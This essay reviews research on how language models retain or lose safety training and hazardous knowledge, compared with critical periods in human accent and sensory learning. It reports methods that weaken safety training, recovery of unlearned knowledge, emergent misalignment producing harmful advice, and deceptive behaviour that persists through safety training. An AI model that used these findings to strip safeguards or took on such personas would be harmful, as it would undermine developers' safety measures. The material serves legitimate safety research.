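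Suppose a developer pretrained a model on 1 trillion tokens and gave it 100 million tokens of safety training, a ratio of 10,000. If the constant is 1, a disturbance that raises the model's loss by 0.0001 bits per token on pretraining text raises it by 1 bit per token on the safety data, which typically halves the probability of each token. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force acts on both but the softer one stretches much further.

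The theorem treats the model as if it had trained on all three sets together, so its result depends on the amount of data in each set and not on which came first. A small set of safety data at the very start of pretraining would be as easy to lose as the same set at the end. Elasticity therefore has more in common with the input account of accents than with a critical period. The theorem also leaves out the large effect that order has in practice. When Constantinescu and colleagues trained models on equal amounts of two languages, one after the other, the models lost the first and kept the second.

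The experiments are more useful evidence than the theorem, which assumes that the frequencies of texts in every dataset follow the same heavy-tailed distribution. Ji and colleagues name this assumption as the main limitation of their theory. The 2024 version is also inconsistent about the direction of the change, because its formulas define a positive change as an improvement in compression but its explanation treats it as a deterioration.

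### Training a model one way and then the other

In the main experiment, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews, then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. The models trained on the largest number of positive reviews wrote the most positive text at first, but after a small number of negative reviews, their positivity fell faster and ended up lower than that of the other models. The decline then levelled off, which the researchers take as a sign that the models had nearly returned to their pretrained behaviour. The same pattern appeared with safe and unsafe answers, and with film reviews when the negative ones came first.

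The first drop was steeper in larger models, across sizes from 0.5 billion to 7 billion weights. It was also steeper in versions of one small model pretrained on more data, across a range of 2 trillion to 3 trillion tokens. If elasticity is the cause, safety training will become easier to undo as developers build bigger models and pretrain them on more data.

However, negative reviews teach the model the opposite of what it learned in the first stage, so a steep drop may show only that larger models learn faster from new examples. Longer pretraining may also make a model more sensitive to any update, as Springer and colleagues found in small models. Either effect could explain the drop without the model having a special tendency to return to its pretrained behaviour.

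Ji and colleagues also tested whether a model returns to an earlier stage of fine-tuning more easily than it moves to a later one. They saved copies of a model after one third, two thirds and all of its fine-tuning, then trained each copy on answers written by the others. Training a later copy on an earlier copy's answers gave a lower loss than the reverse in all 27 comparisons, although in one case the losses were nearly equal (0.1719 and 0.1721). This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the loss also depends on how predictable the answers are, and the earlier copies may have written more predictable ones.

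### A pull that does not come from pretraining

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, offer a different explanation of the rebound. They derive how the probability *s* of a safe answer changes during fine-tuning. Part of the change comes from the new training examples, and part comes from the model's own current predictions. In the simplest case, that second part is proportional to

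−*s* × *C*(safe) + (1 − *s*) × *C*(unsafe)

where *C* measures how concentrated each kind of answer is. It is the sum of the squared probabilities of the tokens the model might use in such an answer. If every safe answer begins with "Sorry", *C*(safe) is 1. If four openings are equally likely, it is 4 × 0.25² = 0.25. Suppose *s* is 0.9 and *C*(unsafe) is 0.25. The model with one opening then has a pull of −0.9 + 0.025 = −0.875 away from safe answers, and the model with four has a pull of −0.225 + 0.025 = −0.2. The narrower habit is more than four times as easy to dislodge, by this measure.

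In this formula, the pull depends only on the model's present state, not on its pretraining data. It works against any lopsided behaviour, whichever stage of training taught it. Consistent with this, Huang and colleagues found that models rebound from bad behaviour as well as from good. After they fine-tuned models on harmful answers, a few steps of training on harmless ones reversed most of the change.

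They also gave models four sets of safety examples that ranged from one fixed template to a wide variety of styles. Models trained on the narrower sets lost their safety faster, even when the second stage used ordinary instructions unrelated to safety. This is a better test than the one with opposite kinds of film reviews, because the new examples did not teach the model to be unsafe. The researchers could not measure the forces in models of this size, so the experiments show only that the trends match the theory's predictions.

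Another of their results is harder to explain as a simple return to pretraining. They fine-tuned models on safe answers, reversed the training until the models behaved as they had at the start, and then repeated the safety training. The longer the first round had lasted, the faster the models relearned. Before the last round, the models behaved alike but already differed internally. After 1,024 steps of safety training and its reversal, Gemma-2-2B assigned the safety examples an average log probability of −1.041 per token, compared with −1.376 for a model that had never seen them. Each token was therefore typically about 40% more probable (*e*^0.335 ≈ 1.40). So fine-tuning, which comes late in a model's training, also leaves traces and produces savings.

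Some harmless examples also weaken a model's safety training more than others. For *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-7B on 3,000 harmless instructions, chosen by the size of the gradient each produced. The share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 2.1% to 18.4% after training on the examples with the largest gradients, but only to 5.8% with moderate ones. The large gradients came mostly from tasks with very short answers, which clash with the longer replies that assistants learn to give. Models trained on these examples also ended up closer to the pretrained model's predictions, as one would expect from elasticity. But the evidence that the updates specifically reverse safety training is modest, with correlations of 0.18 to 0.41 in the final layer and practically none in the middle layers.

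### Testing whether knowledge is hidden or gone

Elasticity concerns behaviour that developers add. Unlearning is meant to take something away. The method that reverses the sign of the update on unwanted text minimises

total loss = −(loss on text to forget) + α × (loss on text to keep)

where α sets how strongly the method protects everything else. Another method, called RMU, scrambles the model's internal activity whenever the unwanted topic comes up and keeps it unchanged for other topics. A third trains the model on wrong answers.

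All three can make a model fail questions it used to answer. To find out whether the knowledge is gone, researchers retrain the model a little and see how quickly it returns. But a model might relearn a fact simply because the retraining taught it again. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) avoided this by using facts that can't be worked out from one another, such as the years of events in the 20th century. After unlearning, they retrained the model on four fifths of the facts and tested it on the rest. Learning the date of one event doesn't reveal the date of another, so if the remaining answers come back, the model must still have had them. They calculated

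recovery rate = unlearned model's accuracy after retraining ÷ original model's accuracy after the same retraining

For facts that Llama 3 8B had learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method. Deeb and Roger increased the strength of RMU unlearning until the model's accuracy on material it was supposed to keep fell to 25%, but retraining still brought back much of the forgotten knowledge. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) also found that current methods tend either to leave the knowledge recoverable or to damage the model badly.

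To check the test itself, Deeb and Roger also built a model that certainly had hidden knowledge. They taught it invented people's birthdays in the first half of its layers, then applied unlearning only to the second half. Retraining raised its accuracy from 35% to 83%. A model that had never learned the birthdays reached only 31% after the same retraining, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

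The exception was birthdays that a model had learned normally, in an extra round of fine-tuning. For these, two of the three unlearning methods had a recovery rate below 35%. Guessing alone would give at least 25%, so these two methods may have removed nearly everything. With RMU, the third method, the recovery rate was still high. Facts from fine-tuning thus seem easier to remove than facts from pretraining, as entrenchment of early learning would predict.

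But the date of a famous event usually appears in many training documents and wordings, whereas the model learned the invented birthdays from one small dataset. This difference in the amount and variety of training could explain the result just as well as timing. Deeb and Roger used only one set of fine-tuned facts, and they suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes. To separate timing from amount, someone would have to put the same invented facts into pretraining and fine-tuning equally often and then try to remove them.

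### Copying the answers into a fresh network

Since 2024, researchers have found a way to remove knowledge much more thoroughly: they discard the model's weights and train a new model on its outputs. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) began by showing why it isn't enough to train the original model to give the right outputs. They trained a small model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and a second model on the English only. They then trained the bilingual model to give the same probabilities as the English-only one on both English and Korean text, until the two models' outputs were almost indistinguishable.

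When the researchers trained both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster. Although it had behaved like a model with no Korean, its weights were different. The researchers also trained a network with random starting weights to copy the English-only model, and it learned Korean about as slowly as the model it copied. The same happened with arithmetic, where the skills to be forgotten were multiplication and division.

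The difference therefore came from the starting weights. Choi and colleagues found the same fast relearning in adoptees, but this comparison is cleaner because Lee and colleagues knew exactly what each network had learned before. But it isn't evidence about the effect of learning a language early, because the model learned Korean and English in the same stage of training.

Developers rarely have a model that never saw the unwanted material. Lee and colleagues therefore applied ordinary unlearning to a model and trained a fresh network on its outputs (distillation). The fresh network picked up the desired abilities and little of the knowledge that unlearning had hidden. In some cases it resisted relearning almost as well as a model trained on filtered data. Distillation worked less well when the unlearning had gone badly. For example, after unlearning arithmetic with a method called RMU, the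 first model still solved 6.8% of the unwanted problems and only 62% of the wanted ones.

Training a network from scratch is expensive, so the researchers also tried damaging the old weights only partly:

new weight = (1 − α) × old weight + α × β × random noise

With α at 0.6, a weight of 0.5 shrinks to 0.2, plus some noise. The damaged model is then trained on the outputs of the undamaged one. A higher α makes the removal more thorough but requires more training to repair the model. At the strongest setting, the resulting model resisted relearning as well as one trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% as much compute.

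These were small models with artificial tasks. On Gemma-2-2B, an ordinary pretrained model, the method made hazardous knowledge harder to relearn but lowered scores on a general knowledge test by about 5%. Some other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues think the repair was too short, since its dataset was only 0.015% as large as the pretraining dataset.

### Models that never saw the material

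Developers can avoid the problem by filtering unwanted text out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, some with all the text and some without documents related to biological threats. They used a list of keywords to flag suspicious documents. In one version, they removed every flagged document, about 8% of the pretraining text. In another, they used a small classifier to review the flagged documents in the last stage of training and kept those it judged harmless. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

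The researchers tested the models on harmless biology questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge. Many of these questions are easy to guess, and always choosing the longest of the four answers gets 46% of them right. The researchers therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone, and in a second test they hid the choices.

The filtered models still knew much less about the topic than the unfiltered one after 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. Earlier safeguards, added after pretraining, had usually failed within a few hundred steps. Retraining on ordinary encyclopedia text did not affect the filtered models' knowledge of the topic, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a safeguard that disrupts a model's internal activity on harmful topics. Filtered models have no hidden knowledge of the topic to recover,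 so retraining has to teach it from the beginning.

The retraining data amounted to less than 0.06% of what the models had already trained on, and a larger dataset might have taught them more, so this result does not mean that a window for learning biology had closed. O'Brien and colleagues also filtered both the pretraining and midtraining data. Their experiment therefore compares models that had trained on the material with models that had not, and gives little evidence about when a model has to train on it.

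Models trained on filtered data could still use the missing information when someone supplied it with the question. Circuit breaking helped prevent this, which is a reason to combine it with filtering, but no defence held up when the researchers both retrained a model and supplied the information. Replacing the missing knowledge with false information in midtraining gave no clear benefit beyond filtering, and further training on the false documents often raised the models' scores. The researchers suspect that even false biology taught the models enough about the subject to guess better.

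### When a small amount of late training changes a great deal

Fine-tuning can change more than the surface of a model, although the evidence so far might suggest otherwise. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can cause bad behaviour in unrelated areas, an effect called emergent misalignment. They trained GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, on 6,000 examples in which the assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not mention them. Afterwards the model sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes in conversations unrelated to code. Nadaf (2026) reports in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the model gave such answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on a broader set of 48. The effect largely disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for the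 same flawed code for a security course, so the apparent intention mattered more than the code.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) by fine-tuning models on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. It also appeared in a model without safety training, so it is not only a loss of that training. They then used a tool, trained on some of GPT-4o's pretraining data, that breaks a network's internal activity into simpler patterns. One pattern, which they call a "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better.

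The fine-tuning therefore seems to have brought out a character that the model could already imitate. Wang and colleagues find further support in reinforcement learning, where rewarding bad advice was enough to produce broad misalignment, even though the score for each answer carries very little information about how to be malicious. These results fit Minder and colleagues' idea of persona binding well.

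Several studies from 2026 support parts of this explanation. Nadaf found directions in a 14-billion-weight model's internal activity that distinguished a reckless speaker from a careful one before any harmful fine-tuning. Blocking these directions during fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% of answers to zero, while blocking the same number of random directions had no effect. But the model had already been through post-training, so the directions may not have come from pretraining. Blocking them also prevented the narrow bad behaviour. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's internal activity before fine-tuning to predict how aligned its answers to different questions would be afterwards. They could also make these predictions from the activity of the purely pretrained model.

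In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for text that activates the relevant patterns. They found recurring stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably make models misaligned, but fine-tuning on questions and answers based on the same content did. Evidently, a model can be trained on stories about villains without adopting their behavior, but it changes when the training examples show the assistant itself behaving like a villain.

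Emergent misalignment is easy to reverse, at least on the surface. Wang and colleagues used 200 harmless examples to fully suppress it in a model trained on insecure code. But Huang and colleagues found that a few steps of harmful training could bring it back after such a repair, so the late change had left a trace too. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues reported that deceptive behaviour they had trained into language models persisted through safety training. Behaviour that a model learns late can therefore resist further training, as early learning can.

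## Why learning slows in brains and in networks, and where the comparison fails

In a critical period, the learner becomes less able to learn something as it develops. Persistence alone doesn't show that this has happened, because behaviour learned late can be as hard to remove as behaviour learned early. Neuroscientists have found mechanisms that reduce the ability to learn in animals, mostly by studying vision. To explain accents, psychologists have also proposed commitment to the sounds of a first language, competition from that language, and the wish to fit in. Some of these causes have close counterparts in networks, and others have none.

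### How a critical period opens and closes in the brain

In the standard experiment, researchers close one eye of a young animal for a few days. Its visual cortex then responds less to that eye and more to the other. Closing an adult animal's eye for the same length of time has little effect.

This period opens after birth, when certain inhibitory cells mature. These cells quieten other nerve cells by releasing a chemical called GABA. According to *Glial regulation of critical period plasticity*, benzodiazepines, sedatives that strengthen the effect of GABA, can open the period early. In animals that lack an enzyme for making GABA, it can be delayed permanently. In Scientific American's *Critical Ingredients for Brain Development*, members of the laboratory that discovered GABA's role say that one type of inhibitory cell, the large basket cell, probably controls the whole process.

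As these cells mature, a mesh of sugars and proteins called a perineuronal net forms around them and makes their connections harder to change. *Early life adversity shapes neural circuit function during sensitive postnatal developmental periods* reports that removing the nets from adult rats reopens the critical period for vision. Structures like these are called molecular brakes. Werker and Hensch (2015), in *Critical Periods in Speech Perception*, apply the same scheme to speech. They argue that researchers should ask what opens critical periods, closes them or allows them to reopen, instead of asking whether they exist.

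The brakes depend partly on experience. Gegenhuber, Sonoda and colleagues (2026) found in *Astrocyte glucocorticoid receptor signalling restricts neuronal plasticity* that when young mice open their eyes, light raises the level of a stress hormone in their blood. The hormone acts on astrocytes, a type of support cell, and as these mature they help the nets form. Mice raised in the dark had a smaller rise in the hormone, and injecting it partly restored their nets. When the researchers removed the hormone's receptor from astrocytes in the visual cortex of adult mice, the nets thinned, and closing one eye for three or four days once again shifted the brain's responses.

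That last experiment had only four or five mice per group, but its result fits the earlier work on networks. It also makes the maturational and input accounts harder to separate, because visual experience helps to end the critical period for vision.

Birdsong is a closer comparison with accents. Zebra finches learn their song in the first 90 days after hatching and hardly change it afterwards. In *Disinhibition enables vocal repertoire expansion after a critical period*, Heim, Mendoza and colleagues (2024) played adult birds an unfamiliar song 200 times a day for four weeks. During each playback, they used light to silence inhibitory cells in an area that controls singing. Four weeks after the treatment ended, all six treated birds had added two to seven new syllables, while none of the four control birds had added any. But the new syllables sounded more like the birds' own old ones than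 like the unfamiliar song. The treatment made the birds able to change their song again but did not make them good imitators, and an adult who wants to lose an accent needs to imitate.

None of this shows what happens to accents in people. Caldwell-Harris and MacWhinney point out that nobody has identified a genetic or neurobiological mechanism that limits language learning. Gegenhuber and colleagues found signs of similar astrocyte development in human brain tissue, with related gene activity rising gradually until adolescence. That would fit a slow decline in learning better than a sudden end at puberty, though the tissue provides no evidence about speech.

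A network can learn from its first update, so it has no equivalent of the inhibitory cells that open a critical period. The brakes that close it have two rough equivalents. A falling learning rate makes every weight harder to change, and the penalty that Constantinescu and colleagues added after first-language training protects the weights that matter most. The penalty may be the better match because experience determines which weights it protects, but in both cases a developer chose to apply the brake.

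A young brain is also still developing while it learns. Taliaz (2026) argues in an opinion article, *Early life shifts in cortical inhibitory–excitatory balance underlies sensitive periods*, that infants learn partly by gaining new inhibitory cells, while adults mostly adjust connections between existing cells. Researchers dispute how many new nerve cells people produce after birth. But if Taliaz is right, an ordinary network learns more like an adult from the start, because training adjusts its weights without adding units.

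### A drug trial with 24 men

If molecular brakes end a critical period, a drug that releases them might help adults learn as children do. Gervain, Vines and colleagues (2013), in *Valproate reopens critical-period learning of absolute pitch*, tested this with absolute pitch, the ability to name a musical note without a reference note. Most people who have it began music lessons before age six. Valproate, a treatment for epilepsy and bipolar disorder, blocks an enzyme thought to act as a brake on plasticity. Drugs that block this enzyme had helped adult mice recover from the effects of poor vision in one eye.

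The participants were 24 men aged 18 to 27 with little or no musical training. They took valproate or a placebo for 15 days. In the second week, they spent about ten minutes a day watching a video that paired six notes with names such as Sarah and David. They then heard 18 piano notes and chose a name for each, so guessing would give three correct answers on average. The 11 men on valproate averaged 5.09 and the 12 on placebo 3.50. (A computer fault had destroyed one man's results.)

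After a break of two to four weeks, 18 of the men switched treatments and trained on six other notes. This time the average score was 2.75 on valproate and 3.33 on placebo, and neither group did better than chance.

The evidence for the drug is an advantage of about one and a half notes in one half of a small trial. The men took no pitch test beforehand, so those who got valproate first may have had a better ear. Gervain and colleagues reply that these men should then have done better in the second half too, and they did not. But the researchers also suggest that the names from the first half interfered with learning the new ones, which could have hidden a difference in ability. Interference also poorly explains why valproate didn't help the men who took the placebo first, because they had learned almost nothing that could interfere.

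Of the 18 men who finished the trial, 17 correctly guessed when they had been on valproate, mostly because of side effects such as drowsiness and nausea. They guessed after trying both treatments, so they may have been less certain during the first half, which produced the positive result. Gervain and colleagues call the trial a proof of concept and ask for replications.

Later work has also weakened the assumption that adults can't learn absolute pitch. *Absolute pitch can be learned by some adults* notes that learning in the valproate trial fell well below the usual standard for absolute pitch. The men on valproate named 28% of the notes correctly, while people with absolute pitch usually name at least 70%. Wong, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *Learning fast and accurate absolute pitch judgment in adulthood*, trained adult musicians for eight weeks without any drug. By the end, the 12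 people analysed could name an average of seven of the 12 notes with 90% accuracy during training. In a stricter final test, their average score rose only from 14% to 32%, but two of them scored 89% and 78%. One of the two had started music at 24.

Wong and colleagues started with 48 trainees and had no untrained control group. Still, two adults reached a level that a strict critical period would rule out. Valproate may speed up such learning, but the valproate trial can't show that the drug reopened the critical period if that period never fully closed.

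Resetting a network's learning rate is the closest equivalent to giving valproate, and it removed nearly all the lasting harm from blurred pictures. The evidence for the reset is much stronger than the evidence for valproate, because researchers can train copies of the same saved network with and without it. Gervain and colleagues call giving a drug to the whole body a rather coarse treatment. Raising the learning rate is coarse too, because it makes everything the network has learned easier to change.

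### Commitment to the sounds of one language

Babies start to specialise in the sounds around them long before anyone would notice an accent. *A Mechanistic Approach to Cross-Domain Perceptual Narrowing* describes an experiment by Werker and Tees with two Hindi consonants that both sound like "t" to English speakers. Babies from English-speaking homes could tell the consonants apart as well as Hindi-speaking adults at 6 to 8 months old, but could no longer do so at 10 to 12 months.

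As babies get worse at telling foreign sounds apart, they get better at the sounds of their own language. *Phonetic learning as a pathway to language* (2008), by Kuhl, Conboy and colleagues, reports that American babies improve at telling "r" from "l" between 6 and 12 months, the age at which Japanese babies get worse at it. Losing unneeded distinctions would not explain the American babies' improvement. Kuhl's explanation is that the brain becomes committed to the patterns it hears most. Typical examples of a sound come to act like magnets, making similar sounds seem more alike, while differences near the border between two sounds become clearer. In the researchers' data, babies who were better at native sounds at seven and a half months went on to learn language faster, while those who were better at foreign sounds learned it more slowly.

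Two minutes of listening can change how a baby categorizes speech sounds. In an experiment that Kuhl and colleagues describe, babies of 6 and 8 months heard syllables that varied gradually between two extremes. Those who mostly heard syllables near the extremes could then tell the extremes apart, but those who mostly heard syllables from the middle could not. *Theta brain rhythms index perceptual narrowing in infant speech perception* reports that this kind of learning weakens from about ten months, and that adults who move abroad gain little from merely hearing the new sounds.

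Exposure to speech may not be the only cause of narrowing. In *Atypical perceptual narrowing in prematurely born infants*, babies born very early still responded to a foreign speech contrast at 12 months, but babies born at term no longer did. Both groups had heard speech outside the womb for a year, so the amount of listening does not explain the difference. It might be due to a biological timetable or to other effects of premature birth.

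Of the proposed causes, commitment has the closest counterpart in networks, in the low layers that the higher ones build on. Plantinga and colleagues see an experiment with adults as support for their account of those layers. In *Learning language with the wrong neural scaffolding*, Finn, Hudson Kam and colleagues (2013) taught English speakers one of two invented languages over four days. Both had unfamiliar grammar, but only one had unfamiliar sounds. According to Plantinga and colleagues, people who learned the language with unfamiliar sounds relied more on general hearing areas of the brain and less on those that handle their native language. Commitment to English sounds thus seems to have affected how they learned grammar.

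The comparison between brains and networks has limits. An adult can hear a new language for years and still keep their old sound categories, but a few thousand updates on French were enough to make a speech model useless at German. Nine-month-old babies learn the sounds of a new language from a person in the room but not from a recording of the same speech, while a speech model can learn from recordings alone.

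### A first language still in use

A kitten with one eye closed suffers more lasting harm than a kitten with both eyes closed. This suggests that the open eye takes over connections that the closed one would have used. In a 1972 experiment, a researcher closed one eye and damaged a small part of the retina in the other. The closed eye later took over only the part of the view that the damaged patch could no longer supply. Kleinman and colleagues reproduced this in their simple network with two pathways. They blocked one pathway early in training and permanently removed one feature from the other. Once unblocked, the first pathway learned only that feature.

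An immigrant's first language might similarly occupy resources that the second needs. The evidence from people is weaker than this analogy suggests, since the Swedish adoptees who had lost their Spanish did no better in Swedish than immigrants who still spoke it. The results from GPT-2 and RoBERTa were also mixed.

Caldwell-Harris and MacWhinney compare the way young adoptees lose a language to catastrophic forgetting in networks. They contrast these adoptees with older children, citing a study of Jewish children who left Germany between the ages of 11 and 15 and joined English-speaking families. These children kept their German, some after 50 years without contact with it. One proposed reason is that they could already read. Literacy links the parts of a language more tightly, so people can keep bringing it to mind when nobody around them speaks it.

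This amounts to replay that no teacher has to supply. An ordinary network being trained on French gets no German practice between batches, and it keeps its German only if a developer adds German examples. This difference may be a large part of why networks forget a well-learned first language so quickly and teenagers don't.

### Wanting to belong

Caldwell-Harris and MacWhinney also argue that people's reasons for learning a language change with age. Immigrant children want their classmates to accept them, and when interviewed as adults, many remember having had no choice but to learn the new language. The same pressure discourages them from using their home language. In families that use two languages, about a quarter of children end up speaking only the one used at school, and parents often find it hard to persuade them to speak the other. Adults usually arrive with an identity and a circle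 of people who share their first language, and they can often get by with an accent.

How much people wish to fit in could explain why some change their accents much more than others. It is less likely to explain the consonant timing of the late learners in Stockholm. Listeners had missed the difference in timing, so it is hard to see how a stronger wish to fit in would have removed it.

A child may want to sound like the classmates they admire, and a language teacher doesn't decide who those classmates are. A network has no wish to sound like anyone, but training can still favour some personas over others through the data and rewards that developers choose.

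### The comparison point by point

| In people | Nearest counterpart in a network | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Maturing inhibitory cells open the period | None | None |
| Molecular brakes end it | A falling learning rate, or a penalty on changing important weights | Partial, since developers can remove both |
| Commitment to native sounds | Low-layer features that higher layers use | Close, but new data alone can overwrite most of the old language |
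| The first language stays in use | Old data mixed into later training | Partial, with mixed effects on new learning |
| Reading and thinking keep a language alive | None, unless developers supply old data | None |
| Identity and the wish to belong | Data and rewards that favour some personas | Weak |
| Speech muscles need retraining | None | None |
| Native speakers provide the standard | A standard that developers write | Poor |
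| An accent is a low-level skill | Values and refusals are high-level behaviour | Poor |

The missing muscles probably matter less than one might think, since Neufeld's students could still learn the movements as adults.

A bigger difference is how much control people have over the learner. Developers can raise the learning rate again, mix in old data or change every weight in the network. They can also go back to a copy saved before the unwanted training, or start again with random weights. Nobody can return an adult immigrant's brain to its state at age five. Someone who controls a model's weights can therefore change its early learning, but it is harder to tell what the drawbacks would be. A saved copy lacks everything the model learned later, a high learning rate can damage other abilities, and retraining a large model is expensive. Networks can also lose some plasticity without the developer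 choosing it, as image networks did when trained on thousands of tasks in a row.

### Measuring an accent and measuring values

Accent researchers can compare learners with native speakers, who exist independently of any experiment and agree fairly well about who sounds foreign. A model's values have no such reference group. Minder and colleagues scored their models against a constitution, but another developer could write a different one, and a model that scored worse on the first might score better on the second. A model taught a constitution's values from the start is a useful control, but its behaviour doesn't define what is correct, as a native speaker's does.

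An accent is also present in nearly every sentence, so Scovel's students needed only a short greeting to detect one. A model's honesty can be observed only when there is some reason to be dishonest. Most ordinary conversations with a model therefore reveal little about its values, and a test of those values depends heavily on which situations its designers thought to include.

### Low-level skills and high-level behaviour

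People go on learning new words throughout life, as *Learning, neural plasticity and sensitive periods* points out, but how well they master a language's sounds and grammar depends much more on the age at which they start. In a related pattern, the speech models kept traces of the lost language mainly in their lowest layers. Refusing a request or preferring honesty is a much higher-level behaviour than pronouncing a vowel, which suggests that values taught early should be easier to change than an accent.

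Being high-level does not by itself make a behaviour easy to overwrite. The main evidence is that the values Minder and colleagues taught early held up better under chemistry training than those they taught late, while refusals, which are also high-level behaviour, mostly collapsed.

The two results can be reconciled if entrenchment depends on how much later learning relies on something, regardless of its level. A model that saw the same well-behaved character throughout pretraining may use that character in many kinds of text, so changing it could affect much of what the model does. Less may depend on a refusal learned from a few thousand examples. This is speculation, since nobody has shown which layers hold these values or what depends on them. The models taught early were also taught throughout pretraining, so breadth of practice could explain the result without entrenchment.

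Plantinga and colleagues' method of swapping layers could help settle this. Researchers could swap the low, middle or high layers of an early-taught and a late-taught model, let the parts adjust to each other, and then train both models on chemistry. If the lasting values moved with the low layers, they would be more like an accent than we would expect of something so high-level.

Even then, early specialisation may leave a permanent trace in the brain and still allow very different behaviour. Norrman and colleagues suggest that the adoptees they studied suppress the brain's response to Chinese tones and use other mental resources to process Swedish, which they speak fluently. That is a good outcome for an adoptee, but suppression is not enough for a developer who wants to remove a dangerous ability from a model.
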